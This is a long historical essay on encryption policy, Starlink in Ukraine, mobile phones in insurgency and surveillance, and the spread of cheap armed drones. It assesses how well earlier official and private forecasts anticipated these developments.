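A group that organises online needs to hide its messages, and the American government had argued over encryption long before the Islamic State existed. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s governments had almost all the expertise. Then academics published practical methods for strangers to exchange coded messages, and in 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released PGP, a free program that put strong encryption on home computers. Copies soon appeared abroad. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years, but they brought no charges.

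Washington tried two ways of keeping access. The first was to allow exports of encryption only with weak keys, in practice usually 40 bits long. Such a key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, which is few enough for an eavesdropper to try them all. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, broke a 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 otherwise idle computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same machines more than 1,400 years.

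In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Each chip also had its own key, which the government split between two agencies. At the start of a call, the chip transmitted the call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a warrant could collect both halves of the chip's key, decrypt the call's key and listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could forge this transmission in about 40 minutes because its checksum had only 65,536 possible values. Few people bought the device.

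Congress asked the National Research Council to study the question. A committee chaired by Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, published its report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, in May 1996. Most members had clearance to hear the government's secret evidence, and they concluded that the debate did not depend on it. The committee judged that widespread private use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and that its benefits outweighed its costs. It recommended leaving encryption free of legal limits inside the United States, loosening export controls and being cautious about schemes like Clipper. It accepted that criminals would use encryption too, and advised the government to develop other means of investigation.

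This was one of the best official forecasts of its decade. The committee's weakest technical judgment was its proposal to let companies freely export 56-bit encryption, with the limit rising over time. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The government dropped most of its export controls in January 2000.

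Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, had warned throughout the dispute that encryption would let drug lords and terrorists communicate with impunity. He foresaw its spread as clearly as the committee did, but expected far more harm from it. In 2014 American police encountered encryption in only 25 of 3,554 court-approved wiretaps, and failed to read it in four. Those figures leave out cases in which investigators did not seek a wiretap because they knew it would be useless. Encryption has become a larger obstacle since 2016, when WhatsApp extended it to the messages of a billion users. Police have found other ways to read criminals' messages, as the committee advised. The FBI secretly ran an encrypted messaging service called Anom, which criminals bought believing it was safe. In June 2021 police in many countries used its messages to arrest more than 800 people.

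In 2024, American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into U.S. telephone companies and reached systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then advised Americans to use encrypted messages.

### Starlink in Ukraine

*Joint Vision 2010* assumed that an army would own the network it fought with. In Ukraine, a private company has owned the most important network. An hour before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used a satellite run by Viasat, an American company whose customers included the Ukrainian military. Two days later Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, for terminals for Starlink, the company's satellite internet service. Musk switched on the service within hours, and the first truckload of terminals arrived on 28 February. Ukraine had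 roughly 50,000 terminals by 2025, and foreign governments, charities and individuals had paid for many of them.

Starlink is useful in battle partly because its satellites orbit only about 550 kilometres up. Conventional communications satellites orbit at 35,786 kilometres, so a message and its reply take at least 480 milliseconds. With Starlink the minimum is about 7 milliseconds, and the actual delay is usually under 50. A crew can therefore watch live drone video and correct artillery fire while the target is still there. The terminal's narrow beam is also hard to jam, and the equipment fits in a backpack. Ukrainian units used it to do much of what Cebrowski and Garstka had wanted, with equipment anybody could order.

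But the company's owner, Elon Musk, could decide where Starlink worked. Musk has acknowledged refusing a Ukrainian request in 2022 to extend coverage to occupied Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet, because he thought it would make SpaceX complicit in a major escalation. Reuters reported in July 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut service in parts of southern Ukraine during a counter-offensive in September 2022, and that troops trying to surround a Russian position lost their connection. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Also in July 2025, a software fault took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, including along the entire front in Ukraine.

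SpaceX could not easily control who bought its Starlink terminals. By early 2024 Russian units were using ones that middlemen had bought in other countries, and later mounted some on long-range drones. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian defence ministry introduced a list of approved terminals and disconnected the rest, and Russian units across the front lost their connections.

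## Mobile phones and smartphones

Troops need a special terminal to use Starlink, but most soldiers, insurgents and civilians already own a mobile phone. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, counted about 4.7 billion people using mobile internet on their own device at the end of 2024. A smartphone combines a radio, a camera, a map, a satellite navigation receiver, motion sensors and a computer that runs other companies' software. Governments paid for some of the early research behind these parts, but no government planned the smartphone.

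### What forecasters expected before the iPhone

Apple released the first iPhone in June 2007. Eight years earlier, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Technology and the Future of Warfare* (1999) reprinted part of a paper by the staff of a national security commission chaired by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. The staff expected wireless systems in 2025 to provide "specialized and niche services" alongside optical fibre, and communications satellites to offer only "limited Internet service". But they also forecast portable devices that would give internet access throughout the world, and a wrist communicator that could include a GPS receiver.

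They were much too optimistic about the computer and too pessimistic about who would own one. They predicted that by 2025 $1,000 would buy 10 billion billion computations per second. A $1,000 graphics card sold that year manages about 56 trillion, so the forecast was nearly 180,000 times too high. Elsewhere in the paper they wrote that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every 18 months. If they had simply applied that rule to the billion computations that $1,000 bought in 1999, they would have got

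10⁹ × 2^(26/1.5) ≈ 165 trillion

which is only three times too high. On ownership, they worried about a growing gap between the "few individuals" who could afford and use the technology and most of the world's population.

The USAF Scientific Advisory Board's *New World Vistas* (1995), a 15-volume study of how to keep American superiority in air and space, proposed something like a smartphone map for aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New World Vistas* (1996), the board wanted every aircraft and planning system to carry a map of the entire world, accurate to one metre, which would take up 10 to 20 terabytes. A phone gets a similar result with far less memory because it downloads only the part of the map its owner is looking at. The board expected commercial companies to supply most navigation, communications and reconnaissance from space. An editorial, Air & Space Forces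 Magazine's *The Shape of Things to Come*, warned that these services would be open to everyone, "including governments unfriendly to us", without mentioning militias or private citizens.

The National Intelligence Council paid more attention to small groups. In *Global Trends 2010* (1997), it expected communications to become cheap enough for most countries to connect to a global network, and organised criminals to use that network to get around governments. *Global Trends 2015* (2000) went further, calling information technology a major building block for "empowering nonstate actors". The council expected terrorists, drug traffickers and arms smugglers to gain better access to information, technology, money and one another. It also raised the prospect of "universal wireless connectivity via hand-held devices", but thought political and economic elites would be the first users in each society.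 In a speech published by the CIA (2000), an intelligence official warned that "little guys" with modest weapons would be able to harm the United States.

The 2004 edition, *Mapping the Global Future*, contained a fictional scenario in which a new caliphate wins followers online. Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (2020) counts this as partly right, since the Islamic State declared a caliphate in 2014. But the founder in the council's scenario was a young preacher moderate enough for the pope to contact. The council also expected decentralised groups to use the internet to reach alienated young Muslims.

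The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025* (2008) came closest to what happened. It predicted that cellular and satellite phones, the internet and commercial encryption, combined with hand-held navigation and devices that could store maps, images and video, would "greatly enable future irregular forces" to organise and carry out dispersed operations. The list covers nearly everything in a smartphone, and the council identified the right users. But the report appeared in November 2008, four months after Apple began selling an iPhone with GPS, so it was partly describing the present.

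A careful observer could have seen the combination earlier. In 1996 American regulators ordered mobile operators to develop a way to locate emergency callers, because a mobile phone has no street address. Many operators did this by putting satellite receivers in handsets. By 2003 Japanese customers could buy phones with both a camera and satellite positioning. None of the earlier forecasters seems to have pictured an ordinary person in a poor country carrying all of these parts in one phone.

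Private forecasters did little better than governments. In the early 1980s the consultancy McKinsey told the American telephone company AT&T to expect about 900,000 mobile subscribers in the United States by 2000. The actual number was 109 million. By the 2000s companies could predict customer numbers more accurately. Deloitte's *TMT Trends Predictions 2005* (2005) forecast about 2 billion mobile subscriptions by the end of that year, and the true figure was about 2.2 billion. How people would use their phones was harder to predict. A speaker in the National Academies' *The Telecommunications Challenge*, from about the same time, marvelled at plans to sell one-minute television episodes for handsets and could not say what the real market would be.

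### Bombs and informants in Iraq

Iraq had almost no public mobile service until the American-led occupation authority licensed three networks in October 2003. Insurgents soon used mobile phones, along with other everyday radio devices, to set off some of their roadside bombs. Terrorists in Madrid used phones to set off the bombs that killed more than 190 people on commuter trains in March 2004. Another bomb failed to explode, and the phone inside it led Spanish police to their first arrests within two days.

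The United States sent thousands of jammers to Iraq, and Congress gave the Pentagon about $18 billion over six years for a new organisation to counter roadside bombs. Jamming worked well enough that many insurgents went back to triggers that used no radio. Roadside bombs were still the leading cause of death among American troops, so phone triggers accounted for only a small part of the bombs' effect.

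Phone coverage may have hurt insurgents in Iraq on balance. The political scientists Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann compared places in Iraq before and after operators switched on new towers between 2004 and 2009. In a 2015 article, they reported that insurgent violence fell when coverage improved. They suggested that residents could report a bomb or a gunman without being seen visiting a police station, and that American forces could intercept more of the insurgents' calls. The Taliban seem to have concluded that phones hurt them too. In 2008 they ordered operators in Afghanistan to switch off their towers at night, when American raids were most frequent, and destroyed towers belonging to companies that refused.

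A 2013 study of Africa by Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach found the opposite. Organised violence was more likely in places with mobile coverage, and they argued that phones made it easier for rebels to coordinate. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on what the government can do. American forces in Iraq could intercept calls and act on tips the same night, while many African governments could not.

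### A mocked warning and the Mumbai attack

In October 2008, analysts in a US Army intelligence battalion drafted a paper on how terrorists might use mobile phones. They had read discussions on jihadist websites about phone navigation, surveillance with phone cameras and software that disguises a voice. They added their own scenarios, some involving Twitter, then two years old. In one scenario, an operative sends pictures from a target area while colleagues elsewhere direct him.

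The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that campaigns against official secrecy, put the paper online, and Wired reported on it. Many bloggers found the paper funny, partly because it listed vegetarians among the activists who used Twitter. Steven Aftergood, who ran the federation's secrecy project, supported the practice of imagining an enemy's next move, but told Wired that if officials had time to worry about Twitter threats, the country was in good shape.

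The Mumbai attack began on 26 November, about a month later. Satellite pictures and satellite navigation had already helped the ten gunmen prepare and reach the city. During the attack, handlers in Pakistan directed them by phone for most of three days. The handlers watched Indian television, told the gunmen what the police and commandos were doing, and urged them to kill hostages. India's government later listed 284 calls, totaling almost 17 hours, between the handlers and the gunmen in three buildings.

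The Army analysts were right that attackers in the field could receive live directions from people far away. They were wrong about the tool, since the handlers needed only phone calls and a television. The gunmen carried separate devices for navigation and calls instead of smartphones, much as the National Intelligence Council had described that month.

The calls were also a weakness, because Indian officers intercepted many of them and the recordings became some of the strongest evidence that the attackers had taken orders from Pakistan. The New York Times, ProPublica and PBS reported in 2014 that British intelligence had been watching one planner's internet use for months before the attack, but that no agency had combined the available intelligence. The group responsible, Lashkar-e-Taiba, had run training camps for years with help from Pakistan's intelligence service, according to American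 and Indian officials. The phones made its gunmen much more effective, but ten untrained men with the same phones probably could not have carried out the attack.

### Cameras and maps in the Arab uprisings

Protesters had used phones against a government long before 2011. In January 2001 Filipinos summoned one another by text message to the demonstrations that drove President Joseph Estrada from office. In the uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010, protesters also used their phones to film. Relatives of Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor who had set himself on fire, filmed the first protest in his town with a phone and posted the video on Facebook. Al Jazeera broadcast it the same day. President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled four weeks later.

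On 28 January 2011, Egypt's government ordered companies to cut mobile service and almost all internet access to keep protesters from using them. Calls returned after a day and the internet after five, but the demonstrations grew in the meantime. The shutdown may have helped the protesters, because people who could not find out what was happening went outside to see. The government also made mobile operators send text messages supporting President Mubarak.

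In Libya and Syria the protests became wars, and rebels used phones to fight. David Kilcullen, a former Australian officer who advised the American government on counterinsurgency, describes this in *The end of high-tech war* (2020), an excerpt from his book *The Dragons and the Snakes*. In 2011, he writes, rebels used Skype, Google Earth and the few phones they had with satellite positioning. By 2014 mortar crews in Aleppo were using phones to aim and to receive corrections from distant observers. He argues that this made armed groups at least as precise as most state forces.

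A phone can give a mortar or artillery crew a more accurate idea of its own position, the direction of fire and where the last round fell. It cannot stop unguided rounds from scattering because of variations in the wind and powder charge. Regular armies had used trained observers and ballistic computers for decades, and the phone made these methods available to people who had neither the equipment nor years of training.

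Kilcullen's argument about dependence is stronger. Rebels used the same satellites and software as Western armies, so no Western government could easily shut these down without hampering its own forces. Armies adopted phones too, and by 2016 Ukrainian gunners were using an Android app to direct their old Soviet howitzers. That December the American security company CrowdStrike reported that Russian military hackers had spread an infected copy of the app, and linked it to very heavy losses of those guns. CrowdStrike later withdrew its figure for the losses after objections from the institute whose data it had used.

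### Civilian reports in Ukraine

In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded, Ukraine's digital ministry set up eVorog ("e-Enemy"), a service on the messaging platform Telegram that let residents report Russian troops and vehicles. To filter out false reports, the service required users to log in with the government app that holds their identity documents. About a quarter of a million people had used it by that spring, according to the ministry.

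That October, volunteers introduced ePPO, an app for reporting drones and cruise missiles. The user points the phone towards the target and presses a button. The phone records its location and compass direction, which give a line on the map. A report from another place gives a second line, and the target is near where the two cross. Ukraine's air defenders said within weeks that the app had helped them shoot down a cruise missile. The app is most useful against targets that fly too low for radar to detect early.

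*The Digital in War* (Feldstein and Ford, 2025) introduces a Carnegie Endowment collection of studies on this kind of participation. One contributor, Jack McDonald, warns that people who pass on targeting information by phone may expose themselves and nearby civilians to attack. Under the law of war, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the International Committee of the Red Cross considers that sending targeting information for a specific attack can count as direct participation. An army may also misuse this rule against people who have reported nothing. Witnesses told journalists that in occupied towns such as Bucha, Russian soldiers searched residents' phones and killed some people they suspected of reporting Russian positions.

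Both services passed information from private individuals to a government at war. Forecasters who expected information technology to empower people outside government had mostly assumed those people would use it against governments.

### What phones reveal about their owners

A mobile network cannot deliver a call without knowing roughly where the phone is, so each phone regularly reports to a nearby tower and the operator keeps a record. The tower can also estimate the phone's distance from the time a signal takes to travel there and back:

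d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. The second-generation networks that spread across the world in the 1990s measured t in steps of about 3.7 millionths of a second, so each step corresponds to roughly 550 metres. Combining measurements from several towers narrows the area, and a phone's satellite receiver can fix its position to within a few metres.

Governments have used these records to kill people. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency and the CIA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata." Metadata here means information about calls, such as their time and place, not what the callers said. Such data identifies a handset, which someone other than the target may be holding.

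Soldiers also reveal their own positions by using phones. On New Year's Day 2023 Ukrainian rockets hit a building in Makiivka where newly mobilised Russians were sleeping. Russia's defence ministry put the dead at 89 and blamed the men for using their phones. Some Russian military bloggers called this an excuse for commanders who had housed hundreds of men in one building, close to ammunition.

Giving up phones can also be dangerous. In February 2024 Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, told his fighters to get rid of theirs because Israel was using them to spy. Hezbollah relied more on pagers, which receive messages without reporting their location. Israel had secretly sold the group pagers with explosives inside, and set them off on 17 September. The next day it did the same with hand-held radios. The two attacks killed about 40 people, including children, and wounded more than 3,000.

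States can also use phones to spy on their own citizens. In 2019 WhatsApp accused the Israeli company NSO Group of helping its customers attack the phones of about 1,400 users, among them journalists and human rights activists. NSO's spyware, Pegasus, could read messages and switch on the microphone. NSO says it sells only to governments, to fight crime and terrorism. Also in 2019, Human Rights Watch reported that police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang used a system that flagged people whose phones had dropped off the network.

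The council's 2000 forecast wrongly predicted that Beijing's ability to control information would be "sharply reduced" by 2015. China instead blocked most foreign social networks, made domestic companies responsible for censoring their users and required people to register phones under their real names. Other governments switch the network off. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. The Hart–Rudman commission's staff had expected new communications to threaten "clinging autocracies", but had also written that capable states, or anyone with enough money, would be able to track people in public places.

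### Whether states or individuals gained more

Phones gave individuals more new abilities than they gave governments. Intelligence services could already follow people, but a villager without a phone could not send a video of a massacre around the world or read a map of a foreign capital. Phones did make surveillance much cheaper. East Germany's secret police needed roughly 90,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers to watch 16 million people, whereas a modern government can get a record of almost everyone's movements from a few companies.

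Mobile phones' effect on political power has favoured governments since the early 2010s. Erica Chenoweth, a Harvard political scientist, found in 2020 that nonviolent mass campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence had succeeded 65 percent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 percent since 2010, though there were more of them than ever. Phones are only one possible cause of the decline, and Chenoweth also points to smaller crowds, weak organisation and governments that had learned from one another. But the decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that networked citizens would overwhelm states that tried to control them.

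In wars, whom phones help depends largely on who controls the network. Every call is a risk for a rebel whose enemy can intercept it, but the same phone is much safer in an area the government cannot reach. Nate Allen, another contributor to the Carnegie collection, argues that in the wars in Ukraine and Nigeria both sides keep adapting to each other's digital tools, which helps explain why neither can win. Governments with advanced forces have still gained more from the data. Interviewed in *Unmatched speed* (Jönsson, 2026), Matthew Ford says that new technology has let the United States find and strike far more targets in far less time, as its war with Iran showed. He adds that it still needed aircraft designed decades ago to deliver the bombs.

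### Cheap parts for other machines

The phone market also changed what people could build. If designing a component and equipping a factory costs F, making each unit costs v, and the company sells N units, the average cost is

F/N + v

Suppose the fixed cost F is $50 million. A maker of specialised military equipment that sells 10,000 units must recover $5,000 on each, while a supplier that sells 100 million units to phone companies must recover 50 cents. Manufacturers sold more than 1.2 billion smartphones in 2024, so even a small supplier to that market can sell in very large volumes.

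The Hart–Rudman staff correctly predicted in 1999 that microscopic mechanical devices etched into silicon would become a major industry, and noted that cars already used them to trigger airbags. Phones use similar motion sensors to turn the picture when the owner turns the screen. In 2010 Apple added a gyroscope to the iPhone, which measures rotation through tiny shifts in a vibrating piece of silicon. These sensors soon cost a few dollars. Demand from phone companies also improved small cameras, radios and processors, and helped make lithium-ion batteries cheaper. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik of MIT found in 2021 that the price of lithium-ion cells had fallen by about 97 percent since 1991.

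Chris Anderson, who ran an American drone company, called hobby drones "the peace dividend of the smartphone wars". A drone needs most of the same parts as a smartphone to stay level, see the ground and find its position. Kilcullen observes that each improvement in phones led to better drones.

The cheap parts did not match the best military ones. If a motion sensor has a constant error b in measuring acceleration, the resulting error in position grows with the square of time:

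error = ½ × b × t²

A constant accelerometer bias of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Expensive inertial systems drift far more slowly. A phone avoids the problem by using satellites to find its position and its motion sensors mainly to track its direction and tilt. Its parts therefore work best where nobody is jamming the satellite signal, and on a battlefield states can afford much better alternatives. In civilian settings, where there is usually no jamming, a buyer with a few hundred dollars can do much of what only a government could do in 1988.

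## Armed drones

An armed drone is an aircraft that carries a weapon but no pilot. The two main types otherwise have little in common. Large drones such as the American Predator and Reaper are about the size of a small aeroplane. They can circle for most of a day above 15,000 feet, out of reach of most guns, while a crew on the ground watches their video and fires guided missiles. A satellite relays the video and commands, so the crew can be on another continent. A Reaper costs roughly $30 million. The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli estimate in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (The Diplomat, 2016) that one such aircraft needs a skilled ground staff of 300 to 600 people.

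Small drones weigh a few kilograms and use the cheap sensors, cameras and batteries that the phone industry made common. The pilot usually stays within about 20 kilometres. A quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, can hover, film and fly home. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone wears goggles showing the drone's camera feed and steers the drone into the target, where it explodes. A typical FPV drone can cost as little as $350, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026).

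Long-range one-way drones, such as Iran's Shahed, belong to neither family. A Shahed is in effect a slow, cheap cruise missile that follows a programmed route for 1,000 kilometres or more and explodes on arrival. The most basic versions cost at least $35,000.

### Forecasts from 2012 to 2016

In 2014 only the United States, Israel and Britain were known to have used armed drones in combat, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Limiting Armed Drone Proliferation* (2014). Unarmed drones were already common. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that more than 75 countries had acquired drones, up from about 40 in 2005. US officials wanted to know whether armed drones would spread the same way and whether to try to stop them with export controls.

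*Armed and Dangerous?*, a 2014 RAND study by Davis, McNerney and colleagues, classified armed drones by range, with a dividing line at 300 kilometres, and by level of technology.

| Type | Example | Who could have it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range, high-technology | Predator | major powers and their allies | even old fighter aircraft can shoot it down |
| Long-range, low-technology | Iran's Ababil | many states | poor sensors, and a radio link that is easy to jam |
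| Short-range, high-technology | Raven, a hand-launched American scout | many states, including hostile ones before long | small payload |
| Short-range, low-technology | model aeroplanes | anyone | small payload, and hard to recover for reuse |

The study found 23 countries that appeared to be developing armed drones, including eight working on the largest class. It found little cause for concern. A Predator flies slowly and needs a radio link, so an air defence system from the 1950s can bring it down. It is therefore useful mainly to a country that already controls the sky, and such a country usually has other aircraft and missiles that can do the same job. Terrorists had simpler options, such as suicide vests and roadside bombs.

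Davis and colleagues concluded that armed drones were "not truly transformative weapons". They used a strict definition, under which a transformative weapon should decisively tilt the battlefield when only one side has it, as German tanks and the doctrine behind them did until Germany's enemies caught up.

The study also warned that small, cheap drones "could become the next IEDs" (improvised explosive devices, such as the roadside bombs of Iraq). Each would do little harm, but insurgents using large numbers of them would wear down American forces over time. The American army was not ready for this because its short-range defences were meant for helicopters. This forecast was accurate, but it takes up one paragraph of a long document. The key findings on the first page include only the possibility that a substate group would use armed drones for psychological effect, which they describe as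 plausible but not necessarily likely.

The Gillis made the sceptical case at greater length in a journal article, *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), which they summarised in two pieces for The Diplomat. They argued that three things would keep drone warfare rare:

1. Designing and building a good drone is hard. France spent about 15 years trying to match American and Israeli models, then gave up in 2013 and bought Reapers.
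2. A drone needs a network around it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Global Hawk surveillance drone flew 3 percent of the surveillance missions and helped to find 40 percent of the Iraqi tanks that American forces destroyed. It could do so only because satellites, command centres and fighter aircraft used what it saw. Without satellites, most countries could not fly a drone much beyond 100 kilometres.
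3. Armed forces need years to learn how to use drones. Even the United States, with millions of flying hours, attributed about 40 percent of its drone accidents to human error.

They concluded that only the richest and most advanced countries could field drones good enough to change the global distribution of military power. One of their summaries dropped this qualification and said that "the use of drone strikes will not proliferate". They had large reusable aircraft in mind, but they also considered armed groups. *Why concerns over drone proliferation are overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016) argued that such groups got much more for their money from mortars and car bombs.

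In 2015, CNAS complained that most writing on drones dealt with high-end military models, even though more than 90 countries and nonstate groups already operated drones of some kind.

T. X. Hammes, the retired Marine colonel who had criticised network-centric warfare in 1998, published a contrary forecast in the same month as Gillis's article. He worked at the Pentagon's National Defense University but wrote in a personal capacity for the Cato Institute, so the paper was not an official assessment. Hammes (2016), in *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses*, predicted that small, smart and cheap weapons might come to dominate combat on land, at sea and in the air, and would spread power to smaller and smaller groups, "extending even to the individual". His main evidence was the decline of the battleship. Between 1914 and 1941 navies nearly tripled the weight of their largest battleships,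 doubled the range of their guns and thickened their armour, but the technology was already mature. Cheaper aircraft were still improving fast, and by mid-1942 they had made the battleship almost irrelevant.

Hammes expected commercial drones to give an insurgent greater range than artillery for much less than $10,000, the price of a single precision fuze. The insurgent could use them to attack vehicles, helicopters and fuel depots. His forecast depended on autonomy. Drones that found their own targets would need no radio link for an enemy to jam, and because they would need no pilots, one small unit could launch thousands.

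### The Islamic State's quadcopters

Davis and colleagues had written that terrorists other than Hezbollah had generally shown no interest in armed drones. In August 2014 the Islamic State released video from a drone it had flown over a Syrian air base before storming the base.

*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, traces the group's use of armed drones. In October 2016 a bomb hidden in one of its drones killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. Within weeks the group's fighters were dropping grenades from modified consumer quadcopters, a type that sold for roughly $500 to $1,500. At the peak in spring 2017 they carried out between 60 and more than 100 such bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. In one 24-hour period early that year, Iraqi troops advancing on Mosul faced about 70 drones, with as many as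 12 overhead at once. Although the United States had complete control of the air above the drones, General Raymond Thomas, who led American special operations forces, said that "our only available response was small arms fire".

The group bought its drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, partly through firms that two Bangladeshi brothers had set up in Britain, Spain and Bangladesh. No government supplied the aircraft, so they are a clearer case of diffusion to a nonstate actor than guided missiles, which came from states.

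The drones killed few people, and the campaign was short. In September 2017, two months after Iraq's government declared victory in Mosul, observers reported only seven sightings. Rassler puts more weight on the example the group set for others.

The Gillis' comparison of drones with mortars and car bombs proved to matter little, because the Islamic State used cheap drones to make those weapons more effective. It corrected its mortar fire with quadcopters. When Iraqi troops blocked Mosul's main streets, it guided suicide drivers through the side streets with live drone video, according to the Lowy Institute.

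### Mass use in Ukraine

Ukrainian volunteers had been buying and adapting drones for the army since Russia first attacked in 2014. After the full invasion of February 2022, charities bought thousands of quadcopters. First-person-view (FPV) drones spread along the front in 2023, partly because Ukraine was short of artillery shells.

The Australian Army Research Centre reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and that more than 500 made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, puts Ukraine's 2025 output closer to three million and Russia's at about two million. The lower estimate for Ukraine is probably more accurate, because the Centre also reports that Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or at least 2.4 million in the year. By either estimate, Ukraine's output rose several hundredfold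 in three years.

Ukrainian officials say that drones struck more than 800,000 Russian targets in 2025, 80 percent of everything their forces hit (Osborne, *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*). By September 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently left office as defence minister, put the share above 95 percent (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). ArmyInform, the Ukrainian military's news agency, claims that drones caused 302,000 Russian casualties between January and late October 2026 (*Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year*, 2026). Ukraine has an interest in reporting high figures, but independent analysts also believe that drones now cause most casualties on both sides.

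The drones cost much less than the weapons they replace or destroy. The prices come from The Kyiv Independent, except for the Reaper and Patriot figures, which are rounded.

| Weapon | Use | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | front-line attack | from $350 |
| Sting | Ukrainian drone that shoots down other drones | $2,300 |
| Hornet | attack up to 200 km away | $5,000 |
| Shahed | long-range one-way attack | from $35,000 |
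| Lancet | Russian one-way drone with a similar range to the Hornet | $68,000 |
| Patriot interceptor | shoots down missiles and aircraft | $4 million |
| Reaper | reusable surveillance and attack aircraft | $30 million |

According to *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026), a $400 drone destroyed a $19 million Russian Mi-28 helicopter in July 2026. Such hits are rare, but the risk of another forces Russia to keep its helicopters farther from the front.

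On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russia's bomber fleet with 117 small drones, which reportedly cost no more than about $1,000 each. Agents had smuggled them into Russia and hidden them in lorries near several air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Pilots controlled the drones through Russia's own mobile phone networks. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and roughly 10 of those were beyond repair, still a serious loss because Russia no longer makes most of these bombers. Davis and colleagues had suggested that a terrorist group might be able to launch small one-way drones from hidden sites inside the target country. Ukraine's state intelligence agency needed 18 months to prepare this operation, and most of the difficulty was in the smuggling.

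Ukraine also attacks Russian industry with long-range one-way drones, with less consistent results. The British defence institute RUSI, as quoted by Euromaidan Press (2025), found that when Ukraine sent 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended target, about ten arrived, and their small warheads often did little damage. At $20,000 to $80,000 per drone, a salvo costs $2 million to $12 million, or $200,000 to $1.2 million for each drone that arrives. Marcel Plichta, who studied the strikes from June 2022 to January 2025 for RUSI's journal, still concludes that they imposed severe costs on Russia. The campaign has grown a great deal since then, and analysts cited by The Kyiv Independent estimate that the strikes forced Russia to cut oil production by 300,000 to 400,000 barrels a day in April 2026.

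### Rebels and criminals

After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, young opponents of the coup formed militias, some of which set up drone units with commercial quadcopters and crop-spraying drones from China. On 27 October 2023 three ethnic armed groups launched a joint offensive in the north-east, in which they reportedly dropped more than 25,000 bombs from drones. Soldiers in isolated hilltop posts had little defence against the drones, and many surrendered. In August 2024 the rebels captured the army's regional headquarters in Lashio, the first that any rebel force had taken.

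Drones were only part of the reason for the rebels' gains in Myanmar. The ethnic armies had decades of experience and their own artillery, and the government's troops were demoralised. The rebels benefited from cheap drones first, but the state caught up within about two years. The army bought thousands of drones, along with jammers, and China restricted the supply of drones and parts to the rebels. Under Chinese pressure, the rebels handed Lashio back in April 2025, and the army retook other towns later that year.

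Criminal groups have faced weaker opposition. Mexican drug cartels began bombing rivals and police from drones around 2020. Mexico's army counted 260 such attacks in the first seven and a half months of 2023, which wounded 42 people, and in 2024 it acknowledged for the first time that cartel drones had killed some of its soldiers. In Colombia, armed groups that live off cocaine and illegal mining did the same. In August 2025 a drone hit a police helicopter supporting the destruction of coca crops, and at least 12 officers died.

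Forecasters worried more about terrorist drone attacks on Western cities than about attacks on Mexican villages or Colombian helicopters. By the end of 2025 no terrorist had killed anyone in the United States with a drone, though the police had stopped several plots.

### One-way drones and the 2026 war with Iran

Iran built one-way attack drones for itself and also gave them to its allies. The Houthis used them against shipping, and in January 2024 an Iraqi militia allied with Iran killed three American soldiers with a drone at a base in Jordan. RAND noted in a 2014 study that Hezbollah's drone attacks on Israel kept failing, but in October 2024 a Hezbollah drone reached an Israeli army base near Binyamina and killed four soldiers.

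When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran answered with drones and missiles against American bases around the Gulf. One drone killed six Americans in Kuwait. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon 2026) reported hits on radars, satellite communications and aircraft at bases in five countries, some of them probably by missiles. The Kyiv Independent attributes more than $1 billion of damage to Shahed drones alone. The war also drained American and Gulf stocks of Patriot interceptors, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026), although defenders fire most of these at ballistic missiles.

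The United States then had to learn from Ukraine, a poorer country. By March more than 200 Ukrainian drone pilots had gone to the Gulf to help shoot down Iranian drones, and the Americans installed a Ukrainian drone-tracking system at an air base in Saudi Arabia. *Iran war's new defence lesson* (Stephen N R, 2026) described how, by August, companies in several countries were racing to produce interceptors for about $5,000 each.

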